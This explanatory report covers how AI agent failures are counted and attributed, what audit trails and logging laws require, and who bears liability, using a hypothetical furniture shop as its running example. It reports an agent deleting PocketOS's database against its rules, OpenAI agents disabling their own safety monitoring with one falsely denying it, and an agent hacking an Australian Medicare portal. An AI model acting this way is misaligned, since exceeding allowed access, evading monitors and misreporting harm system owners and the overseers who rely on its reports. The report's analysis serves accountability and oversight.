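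Nobody knows the true number of failures. The public learned about PocketOS because its founder wrote an angry post, and about the briefing note at Amazon because reporters obtained internal documents. Other companies may have kept their failures quiet or not noticed them. Amazon took five months to spot the overrun on a failed AI project that cost $1.8 million, according to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026).

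People who compile lists of AI incidents must also decide what to count. They could list Amazon's March 2026 outages as zero, one or several AI incidents, depending on whether they believe the company's account, its internal review or the headlines.

Entries can also go out of date. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss", and a report in the AI Incident Database describes a recovery expected to last weeks. Both fit Crane's first post, but Railway restored the data within days. Adding up losses from such entries would overstate the damage at PocketOS.

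These collections help deployers learn what can go wrong, such as a forgotten token with too much access. To estimate how often things go wrong, a deployer has to record all of its own agent's tasks, including the uneventful ones. Even then, rare failures are hard to rule out. If the furniture shop's agent completes 300 tasks without a harmful action, the shop can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 tasks a year, that could still mean up to 100 harmful actions.

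## Can anyone establish which step or which agent caused a failure?

A company can count its agents' failures to learn how often they go wrong, but to answer for a particular failure, it also has to find out which agent made the error that decided the outcome, and at which step. Engineers call this failure attribution. A person can do it by reading the log, but this is slow, so researchers have been trying to automate it since 2025.

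### The decisive error

Most of this research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let $\tau$ be the record of a run, with $Z(\tau)=1$ if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. For a failed run, the decisive step is

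$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\},$$

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

Suppose a customer returns a lamp to the furniture shop. Its list price is €120, but she bought it in a sale for €80. Five agents handle the refund.

| Step | Agent | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the others to find out what the customer paid and refund that amount |
| 2 | Records agent | Opens the order (list price €120, paid €80) and reports "Price: €120" |
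| 3 | Refund agent | Prepares a refund of €120 |
| 4 | Checker | Compares the refund with the reported price and approves it |
| 5 | Payment agent | Submits €120, which the bank rejects because it exceeds the original payment |

The failure appears at step 5. An engineer who searched the log for an error message would start with the payment agent, which only submitted the amount it received. The decisive error is at step 2, because if the records agent had reported €80, the other agents would have refunded €80. A correction at step 3, 4 or 5 could also have led to the right refund, which is why the definition specifies the earliest step.

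A step that inherits a mistake can look worse than the step where the mistake began, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls downstream contamination. This problem is common. Of 391 errors that *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) classified in agents' logs, only 33% were root errors. Another 40% had propagated from earlier errors, and 27% had amplified them.

The definition also assumes that the later steps would have gone right after the correction, which nobody can confirm from a log because the correction was never made. Some failures have several causes, and no single correction would have prevented them. For these, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, choose the correction that would have reduced the failure most.

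Experts find it hard to identify the cause of a failure too. Zhang's three annotators spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Other kinds of failure are easier to label. For *CUADebug* (2026), two annotators studied 204 failures of computer-operating agents and chose the same step in 85.8% of cases before discussing them.

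### How the methods work

The simplest method is to give the log to a language model and ask which step was decisive. The model can read the whole log at once, or go through it step by step and stop at the first mistake. It can also search by halves, first deciding whether the mistake lies in steps 1 to 3 of the lamp log or in steps 4 and 5, then dividing the chosen part again. All three approaches take little compute, but they give only the model's judgment of the log and don't test what would have happened if the step had gone differently.

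Replay provides that test. An engineer restores the state of the system before step 2, replaces "€120" with "€80" and lets the agents continue. If the refund goes through, that is direct evidence that step 2 mattered. Agents vary from run to run, so one rerun isn't enough. The engineer also needs a copy of every system the agents touched. Some methods described as counterfactual skip the rerun. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, EMFA, which uses a model to judge whether repairing a step would have saved the task.

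A third approach compares many runs of the same task. If the records agent reports the list price in nine of ten failed refunds but in only one of ten successful ones, that action may have caused the failures. FAMAS, a method from 2025, ranks actions this way. But the bank's rejection also appears in every failed run, so someone still has to work out which actions caused the failure and which resulted from it.

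Dependency graphs are meant to help with that separation. The software draws an arrow from each step to the later steps that used its information, then traces the failure back along the arrows. In the lamp log, the arrows run 2 → 3 → 4 → 5. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the two rankings at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The retrieved table included *Demon Slayer*, but the comparison left it out, so the error lay at step 16. A language model usually draws the arrows and can get them wrong.

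### How often they find the right step

Zhang and colleagues released their 184 labelled failures, from 127 multi-agent systems, as a benchmark called Who&When. Their best method for identifying the agent that caused a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and their best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time, barely better than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell almost to zero.

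Finding the agent that caused a failure is easier than finding the step, because one agent often acts at many steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can therefore name the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Later methods have done much better on the same failures. The FAMAS and DuoTrace figures come from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The EMFA figures combine its published results for the two parts of the benchmark.

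| Method | Published | Design | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the original methods | May 2025 | A model reads the log | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| FAMAS | 2025 | Compares repeated runs | 57.6% | 29.3% |
| DuoTrace | August 2026 | Picks out unusual steps, then a model judges them | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| EMFA | October 2026 | Traces how errors spread, then a model judges possible repairs | about 69% | about 45% |
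| DeFA | October 2026 | Builds dependency graphs, then a model judges the candidates | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The ranking of the newest methods means little. DeFA found the right step in five more of the 184 failures than DuoTrace did, and the methods ran on different models. Researchers have also been refining their methods on these failures since 2025, which tends to inflate the later results.

Progress since 2025 seems to have come more from better organised evidence than from better models. When Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, the whole log at once, it identified the right agent 62.5% of the time but the right step only 17.9% of the time. With DeFA's graphs, the same model identified the right step 52.7% of the time.

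Scores are much higher when researchers plant the error and so know where it is. On a sample from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with planted errors, DeFA named the right agent in 85.4% of cases and the right step in 80.3%. Even a model that simply read the whole log named the right step in 69.7% of cases. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The labels on natural failures may also be unreliable, partly because the logs leave too much out. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the recorded outputs.

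A method that identifies the right agent 72% of the time provides only weak evidence against a particular supplier in a single failure. It is more useful for finding patterns across many failures. Even the methods of 2025 correctly identified which agent in one hand-built system made decisive errors most often. The furniture shop could learn from 100 failed refunds that its records agent needs attention, and still be unsure which agent caused any single failure.

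### Do the labels mark the cause?

These percentages measure agreement with labels, which people usually assigned by reading logs. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such labels in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* by rerunning the agents. They resumed a coding agent's failed run repeatedly from each of many steps and recorded how often the agent succeeded from each one.

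Call the chance of success after step $t$ $V_t$, and the chance at the start $V_0$. The loss at step $t$ is $V_{t-1}-V_t$, and that step's share of the failure is

$$\rho_t = \frac{V_{t-1}-V_t}{V_0}.$$

In a failed run, the shares add up to 100%. Suppose the lamp refund starts with an 80% chance of success. After step 2 the chance is only 10%, and it isn't zero because the checker occasionally looks at the original order. It falls to zero when the checker approves the refund at step 4. Step 2 accounts for 70 of the 80 percentage points lost, so its share is 87.5%, and step 4 has the remaining 12.5%. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest loss the decisive one. Unlike the original definition, their measure can divide a failure among several steps.

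In one study, researchers asked four leading models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step. The researchers then tested 95 of the marked steps, and at 64 of them the agent's chance of success didn't fall. A human annotator did little better, finding the decisive step in 2 of 23 labelled runs. The two newest models also reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded, so an investigator who asks a model for the mistake will probably get one whether or not it affected the outcome.

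Some of the models' labels may still be correct, because the models had to find the first mistake, and an agent can make a real mistake early and still have every chance to recover. The measurements are also uncertain. The researchers confirmed both ends of the largest drop with at least 32 restarts in only 13 of the 47 runs, and the roughly 16 restarts on each side of a marked step can miss a small loss. Still, the measurements were the better guide for repairing an agent. Restarting it at the measured point raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a model's label brought no improvement.

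Such measurements require an average of 331 restarts per failed run. They also require engineers to restore the system exactly, which worked for only 70 of 94 runs even in isolated test environments. Live systems can include things that can't be restored, such as the inboxes of a shop's customers, so investigators often have only the log.

### Why the decisive step doesn't settle responsibility

Even when everyone agrees on the facts, the answer can depend on the rule used to choose the decisive step. Chen and colleagues blame a checker that misses an error it was supposed to catch, because the system could still have recovered until then. If the checker's job was to compare refunds with the original order, their rule moves the decisive error in the lamp case from step 2 to step 4. EMFA has its own rules for choosing between an agent that wrote a bad plan and one that carried it out. Both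 approaches involve judging which agent had which duty. Some recent studies accept several defensible answers for one failure, according to *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

An agent may also err because of its instructions. Suppose the planner had asked only for "the price of the lamp". The records agent could then reasonably have answered €120, and investigators would turn to whoever wrote the planner's instructions, probably the application builder.

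These methods choose among the steps in the log, so they can't identify a confirmation step that was never built, and problems with access are also harder to find. A search of PocketOS's log would have led to the agent's deletion request, but people had earlier chosen the settings that let the token delete volumes without a 48-hour delay. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore searches the Who&When logs separately for faults in the software around the agents.

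Finding that the records agent caused the failure is also only a partial answer, because an agent is not a legal person. If one model plays all five roles in the lamp case, with different instructions and permissions for each, the finding shows the shop which ones to inspect. If an outside firm supplied the records agent, the finding could support a claim under that firm's contract, though a court would still apply its own tests of causation.

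### What an audit trail has to hold

An audit trail is a record an investigator can use to reconstruct events. To support a finding about the lamp refund, it would need at least the following.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the model had changed since the last correct refund, and which model to use in a replay |
| Instructions, including messages between agents | Whether the planner asked for the price or for the amount the customer paid |
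| Retrieved documents, as the agent received them | Whether the order showed €80 at that moment |
| Permissions in force | Whether the payment agent could submit any amount, and who allowed that |
| Tool calls, with inputs, results and times | What the payment agent sent to the bank and what came back |
| Approvals | Who or what approved €120, and what information they had |

Many logs keep only what each agent wrote. In the lamp case, such a log would contain "Price: €120" but not the order the agent read. An investigator couldn't tell whether the agent misread a correct order or accurately reported a wrong one, and different companies may be responsible for the two errors.

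Chen and colleagues used 220 failures with complete records to measure how much missing records affect diagnosis. Given only the agents' outputs, a model that could search the log identified the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. Adding the agents' inputs and details of the system's setup raised these figures to 66% and 30%. Letting the model rerun steps raised step accuracy to 33.3% but barely changed agent accuracy. Complete records therefore helped more than rerunning steps, but even with both, the model got the step wrong two-thirds of the time.

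Ordinary monitoring may be enough to detect a failure but not to explain it. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) simulated office workflows in which one component selected the wrong record, an error that had no visible effect until several steps later. Five models were then given different versions of the log. With only the fields that common monitoring standards cover, the models detected nearly every failure but located its origin at most 0.5% of the time. With the full log, they located the origin 33.8% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. Removing the entries for what each component had selected reduced this to zero.

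Zhu and Pu designed these faults to stay hidden, so the contrast is probably starker than in most real systems. Their advice to link each decision to the information behind it is still sensible. They also built pairs of failures that had different origins but produced identical logs. The only correct answer was that the origin could not be determined, but two of the five models named a single origin every time.

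A detailed audit trail contains customers' data and company secrets, so it can itself leak. It is also much less reliable as evidence if the agent under investigation can edit it, so the surrounding software should write the trail somewhere the agent's credentials don't give it access.

### Which records the law requires

The EU's AI Act specifically requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, but the requirement is not yet in force. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. They would probably never apply to the lamp refund, because handling refunds isn't a high-risk use.

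Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and developers of the most capable ones to document and report serious incidents. These records describe the model and its serious incidents, but they don't show what a shop's agent did on a particular day.

EU data protection law comes closer to that. A company must document every personal data breach, including the facts, the effects and what it did in response. The furniture shop would therefore have to document the email that disclosed Peter Hall's address. Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU must also record all incidents involving their IT, whether or not AI played a part.

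The United States has no general federal rule on agent logs. But a company that can reasonably foresee a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, and a federal court can penalise it for losing electronic ones. This duty applies only to records that exist, so a company that never logged its agents' inputs has no input records to preserve.

None of these rules requires all six kinds of record in the table. Even the AI Act mostly leaves the contents of a log to the provider, except for minimum fields for some biometric systems. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough if someone discovers an error a year later. Companies that expect to answer for their agents, or to blame a supplier, will need to agree on fuller records in their contracts.

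### The agent's own account

An investigator who lacks a good log and asks the agent what happened may get a false answer. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agent made this denial to a human programmer. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

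An agent's denial, like the PocketOS agent's written confession, is generated text, so an investigator has to check it against the tool calls. A false denial doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

The reasoning that many models write out before they act is more useful, because it dates from the time of the decision and may mention the information the agent relied on. In the lamp case, it might show that the records agent took "price" to mean the list price. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in tests of new models that this written reasoning is becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as one of several changes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these changes are happening faster than the institute expected.

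Asking a different model to explain the failure avoids relying on the agent under investigation, but that model can cite good evidence and still misidentify the original error. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 270 real failures of agents that work with images. The best setup, GPT-5.6 Sol with tools for searching the record, scored 76 out of 100 for supporting its diagnosis with evidence but 39 for locating the original error, even with partial credit for near misses. Its accounts of how the error spread scored 85 for consistency with the record but 3 for matching the links between steps that human annotators had identified.

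An investigator can still use such an explanation to decide where to look first. If it attributes the failure to step 2 of the lamp refund, the investigator can check whether the order, as the records agent received it, showed that the customer had paid €80.

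## Who is liable when an agent's action causes damage?

Finding the faulty step doesn't settle who has to bear the loss. Philosophers were already arguing twenty years ago about whether anyone can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. A court decides the narrower question of whether a particular claimant can prove a claim against a particular defendant.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. For an ordinary machine, the instruction manual determines who has that control. An operator who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do and is responsible for the result, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does not work as specified.

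Learning machines upset this division. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. No operator gave a command that caused the delay. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay. The lift also learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of its design. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible, and that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

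Unlike the lift, most of today's agents don't change their weights while they work, but their developers can't predict each action either. The usual reply to Matthias is that other kinds of control matter besides control over a single action. Somebody chose to install a self-adjusting lift and could have added a rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes. At PocketOS, people had likewise decided what the agent's token could delete. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different matter, but it is the main one for anyone seeking compensation.

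The reply doesn't close the gap completely, because an agent may still do harm when everyone involved has taken sensible precautions, and then nobody deserves blame. Matthias himself compares this to a Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, where society absorbs the cost. A small business that loses money because of an agent has no such arrangement, and it bears the loss unless the law shifts it to someone else.

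Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, warned of this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over a confusing situation at short notice.

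In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been watching a television programme on her phone. They also criticised Uber for failing to guard against that kind of inattention.

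### An order for 5,000 chairs

Suppose the furniture shop uses a purchasing agent. An employee, Nadia, types "Order 100 of the stacking chairs". The supplier sells them on its website at €80 each, in pallets of 50, so the right order is two pallets for €8,000. The agent enters 100 in a field that counts pallets. The supplier's software automatically accepts an order for 5,000 chairs at €400,000, which the shop can't pay.

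As in the Hall case, an AI company developed the model, a software firm built the agent, and the shop supplied the credentials. The shop had set no spending limit, and the software firm's product didn't prompt it to set one. Nadia's request was accurate, but she is the person her manager is most likely to blame.

| Claim | Who would sue whom | What the claimant must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
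| Contract of sale | Supplier v. shop | The order counts as the shop's, and no excuse such as mistake applies | Probably succeeds |
| Software contract | Shop v. software firm | The firm broke a promise, and the contract doesn't exclude the loss | Recovers little |
| Negligence | Shop v. software firm or model developer | A duty of care, carelessness, causation and a kind of loss the law compensates | Probably fails |
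| Product liability | Shop v. software firm or model developer | A defect that caused an injury or certain property damage | Fails |
| Consumer protection | Regulator v. software firm | A misleading claim or an unfair practice | Depends on what the firm advertised |

### Is the shop bound by the order?

In law, an agent is someone who can commit another person, the principal, to a contract. *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying*, published by the law firm Venable in April 2026, sets out the American rules. The principal is bound if it actually gave the agent authority, or if its conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that it had. A principal that learns of an unauthorised act and accepts the benefits ratifies it. Venable notes that US courts have yet to rule definitively on an AI agent that exceeds its limits. A human agent who does so can be sued and share the loss with the principal,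 but an AI agent can't because it has no money and no legal personality.

If a shop's AI agent places an order with a supplier, the supplier may be able to enforce it without relying on agency law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If the shop gave its agent a working account with no spending limit, it would struggle to deny that the order was its own. Schneier reaches the same result by analogy with human agents, whose signed contracts bind the company they act for.

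The shop's best defence is mistake. American courts may release a party from a contract if the other side had reason to know of a serious mistake. The shop had never ordered more than four pallets, so a sales clerk would probably have phoned to check an order for 100, but the supplier's software did not flag it.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trader's program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. A majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the trades were binding. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, they considered what its programmer had known, and found that he hadn't set out to exploit anyone's mistake. On that reasoning, a supplier that automates its order desk is better protected than one whose clerk reads the orders and could notice a mistake. However, the judges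 stressed that the programs in this case always gave the same output for the same input, and they left open how the law should treat less predictable ones.

German law is more lenient towards the party that made the mistake. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice let an online shop cancel a sale after its software had changed a laptop's price from €2,650 to €245. A party can cancel even if the other side didn't notice the error, but it must compensate the other side for what it spent in reliance on the deal. Our furniture shop could then owe little more than wasted transport costs. A court would first have to decide whether an agent's misreading of a form counts as the same kind of mistake.

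Even if the contract stands, the shop may not owe €400,000. If it refuses the 98 surplus pallets before they leave the warehouse, an American court would usually expect the supplier to try to resell them. If the 4,900 chairs then sell for €60 each instead of €80, the supplier's loss is €98,000 plus its expenses. The shop must act quickly and consistently, because selling even a few hundred of the surplus chairs could amount to ratification.

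The agent may also have committed the shop to the supplier's terms, such as a ban on returns. Venable expects companies to be bound by terms their agents accept, even if no human clicked anything. Some websites prohibit agents altogether. At an early stage of *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the court treated Amazon's ban on automated access as controlling, even though users had given Perplexity's AI shopping agent permission to shop there for them.

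### Can the shop pass the loss on?

The shop's most direct claim is under its contract with the software firm. If the firm promised that the agent would confirm any order above €10,000, the missing confirmation is a breach and the shop needn't prove carelessness. A vaguer promise, for example that the software will work "substantially as described", gives the shop a much weaker claim.

For negligence, the shop must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions. American lawyers often explain reasonableness with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

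$$B < P \cdot L ,$$

where $B$ is what the precaution costs, $P$ is the probability of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss. Say that approving large orders would take €300 of staff time a year, and that there is a 1% chance each year of a €98,000 mistake. The expected loss is €980, so the limit was worth having.

The defendants could reply that nobody could have foreseen this particular error, which is a legal version of Matthias's argument. But negligence usually requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, and it is foreseeable that software that makes purchases will sometimes order the wrong quantity. Monroy, a trial consultant, warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. This is a prediction, not a rule of law, but if it is right, a company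 that says it never expected the error may strengthen the case against it.

The formula also counts against the shop, because it could have set the limit itself. Suppose a court found the shop 60% at fault and the software firm 40%. In Germany the shop could recover 40% of its loss. Most US states would award it nothing, because they bar claims by anyone who bears more than half the fault.

The claim would probably fail before it got that far. The loss here was purely financial, with no injury or property damage, and courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate such losses through negligence, particularly when the parties could have dealt with the risk in a contract. A claim against the model developer would be even harder to win, since the shop would have to prove that a more careful developer's model would have read the form correctly.

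### What the new European directive covers

Claimants in product liability cases don't have to prove carelessness. In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the old rules continue to govern earlier products.

Under the new directive, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court can consider its ability to learn after it goes on sale. But if a company withholds records that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult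 to prove and the claimant shows that it is at least likely.

The shop can't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. PocketOS couldn't have claimed either, for the same reasons. But a customer injured by a motorised bed because its built-in AI ignored a safety limit could sue the bed's manufacturer and, if the AI was the defective part, the firm that supplied it. Neither company could rely on a disclaimer in its terms. The manufacturer could still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of poorly understood models may try to use this defence.

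In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have required courts to presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims.

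American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go forward after a teenager's suicide. A claim over the chairs would fail there too, since product liability doesn't normally cover a purely financial loss.

### If the buyer were a consumer

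A private person whose agent orders 100 chairs is in a much better position. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, whether they or their agent placed the order. There are exceptions, including for goods made to order.

US federal law limits what cardholders owe for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but that limit may not cover purchases made by an AI agent. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and a customer who gave an agent the card details so that it could shop may well have authorised it. Schneier asks whether Visa, which has announced a partnership with OpenAI on agents that make purchases, will take responsibility when an agent buys something the customer doesn't want. The companies could settle this in their terms without waiting for a court ruling.

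Regulators can intervene even if no customer sues. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims and against practices that cause consumers substantial injury they can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. If the software firm had advertised an agent that "never exceeds your budget", the FTC might have a case. Only the FTC can enforce its statute, so a private claimant would have to sue under another law.

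### Ferguson's position and its limits

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, thinks existing law is enough for now. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Brinsa reports that he also suggested the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan describes reports that the agency has begun investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models, partly over incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

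Brinsa stresses that these remarks are not backed by any rule, statute or court decision. Ferguson's record also suggests a narrower position than the headlines do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he believed a company isn't liable merely for selling something others could misuse. The FTC set that order aside in December 2025. The same day he dissented, he supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading customers about what its AI could do. He seems to give more weight to what a company knew, controlled and claimed than to what its model could do.

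The FTC's chairman has also told lawmakers that the agency shouldn't become an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the agency to review its earlier investigations for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A future chairman could take a different approach without a change in the law.

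AI agents can act against or beyond their instructions. The PocketOS agent broke its written rules, and an OpenAI agent asked only to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. Ferguson said that when AI companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it was told. That claim is too broad, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a company can be responsible for an act it never ordered.

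### Laws against blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California's Civil Code, as amended by AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024 that prevents companies from blaming generative AI when they violate the state's consumer protection laws.

AB 316 rules out one defence without creating a new claim, so the furniture shop would still have to prove negligence or a breach of contract. The statute expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer therefore can't defend itself by blaming the AI, but it can argue that it had no reason to expect the damage and that the shop should have set a limit. In a well-argued case, these defences may differ little. The statute matters more when several companies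 each blame the AI, because it forces them to argue about their own conduct.

Bills in the US Congress would go further. In October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Senate negotiators had earlier drafted a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That draft would also have overridden state AI laws, possibly including AB 316.

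None of these was law in early December 2026. They also emphasize harm to third parties, such as when an agent damages a stranger's systems, so they would do little for the furniture shop, which bought the agent and agreed to its terms.

### Who must be told, and when?

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent tried and failed to obtain unpublished data from an Australian health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

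OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it told Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

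OpenAI first told someone in government 83 days after the breach, and the prime minister's office heard about it after 92. OpenAI hadn't documented the incident for up to 54 of those 83 days, and after documenting it, waited at least 29 more to tell the government. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A government review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate.

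OpenAI had developed the model, deployed it and set it the task, so there was no problem of many hands. But nobody could question the company about something they didn't know had happened. Data breach laws usually make the organisation that holds the data responsible for reporting a breach, and Services Australia couldn't report an intrusion it hadn't noticed.

Rules written for AI developers may not close this gap. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on powerful models that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office. The definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. The law also doesn't require developers to warn the owner of the system their agent entered.

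The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. One is to consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. A deadline that runs from discovery would have required OpenAI to act in August, but it would not have covered the weeks before that, when the incident was in the company's own records and nobody had found it.

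Compensation would be a weak incentive in this case. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, so Services Australia could claim little beyond the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. Criminal law is also a poor fit. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a US Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, since the main American statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access in this case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one proposed solution, a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

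### How disclaimers and exclusions move the loss

The furniture shop has no such offence to rely on, and its contract probably caps liability at the usual amount of about a year's fees. If the shop pays €6,000 a year for its purchasing agent and has lost €98,000, a successful claim still leaves it with a loss of €92,000. The cap usually covers negligence as well as breach of contract, so suing for negligence instead doesn't avoid it. Some countries restrict such clauses. German law, for instance, doesn't allow standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence, but the shop would have to prove that the firm's negligence was gross.

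The software firm may have accepted a similar cap from the model developer. If so, each company has limited what it owes to the next, and the shop that deployed the agent, which has the least power to negotiate, has nobody left to pass the loss to. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that the shop knows how much it can afford to lose and could have set a spending limit. The argument is weaker for an error inside the model, which the shop can neither inspect nor correct.

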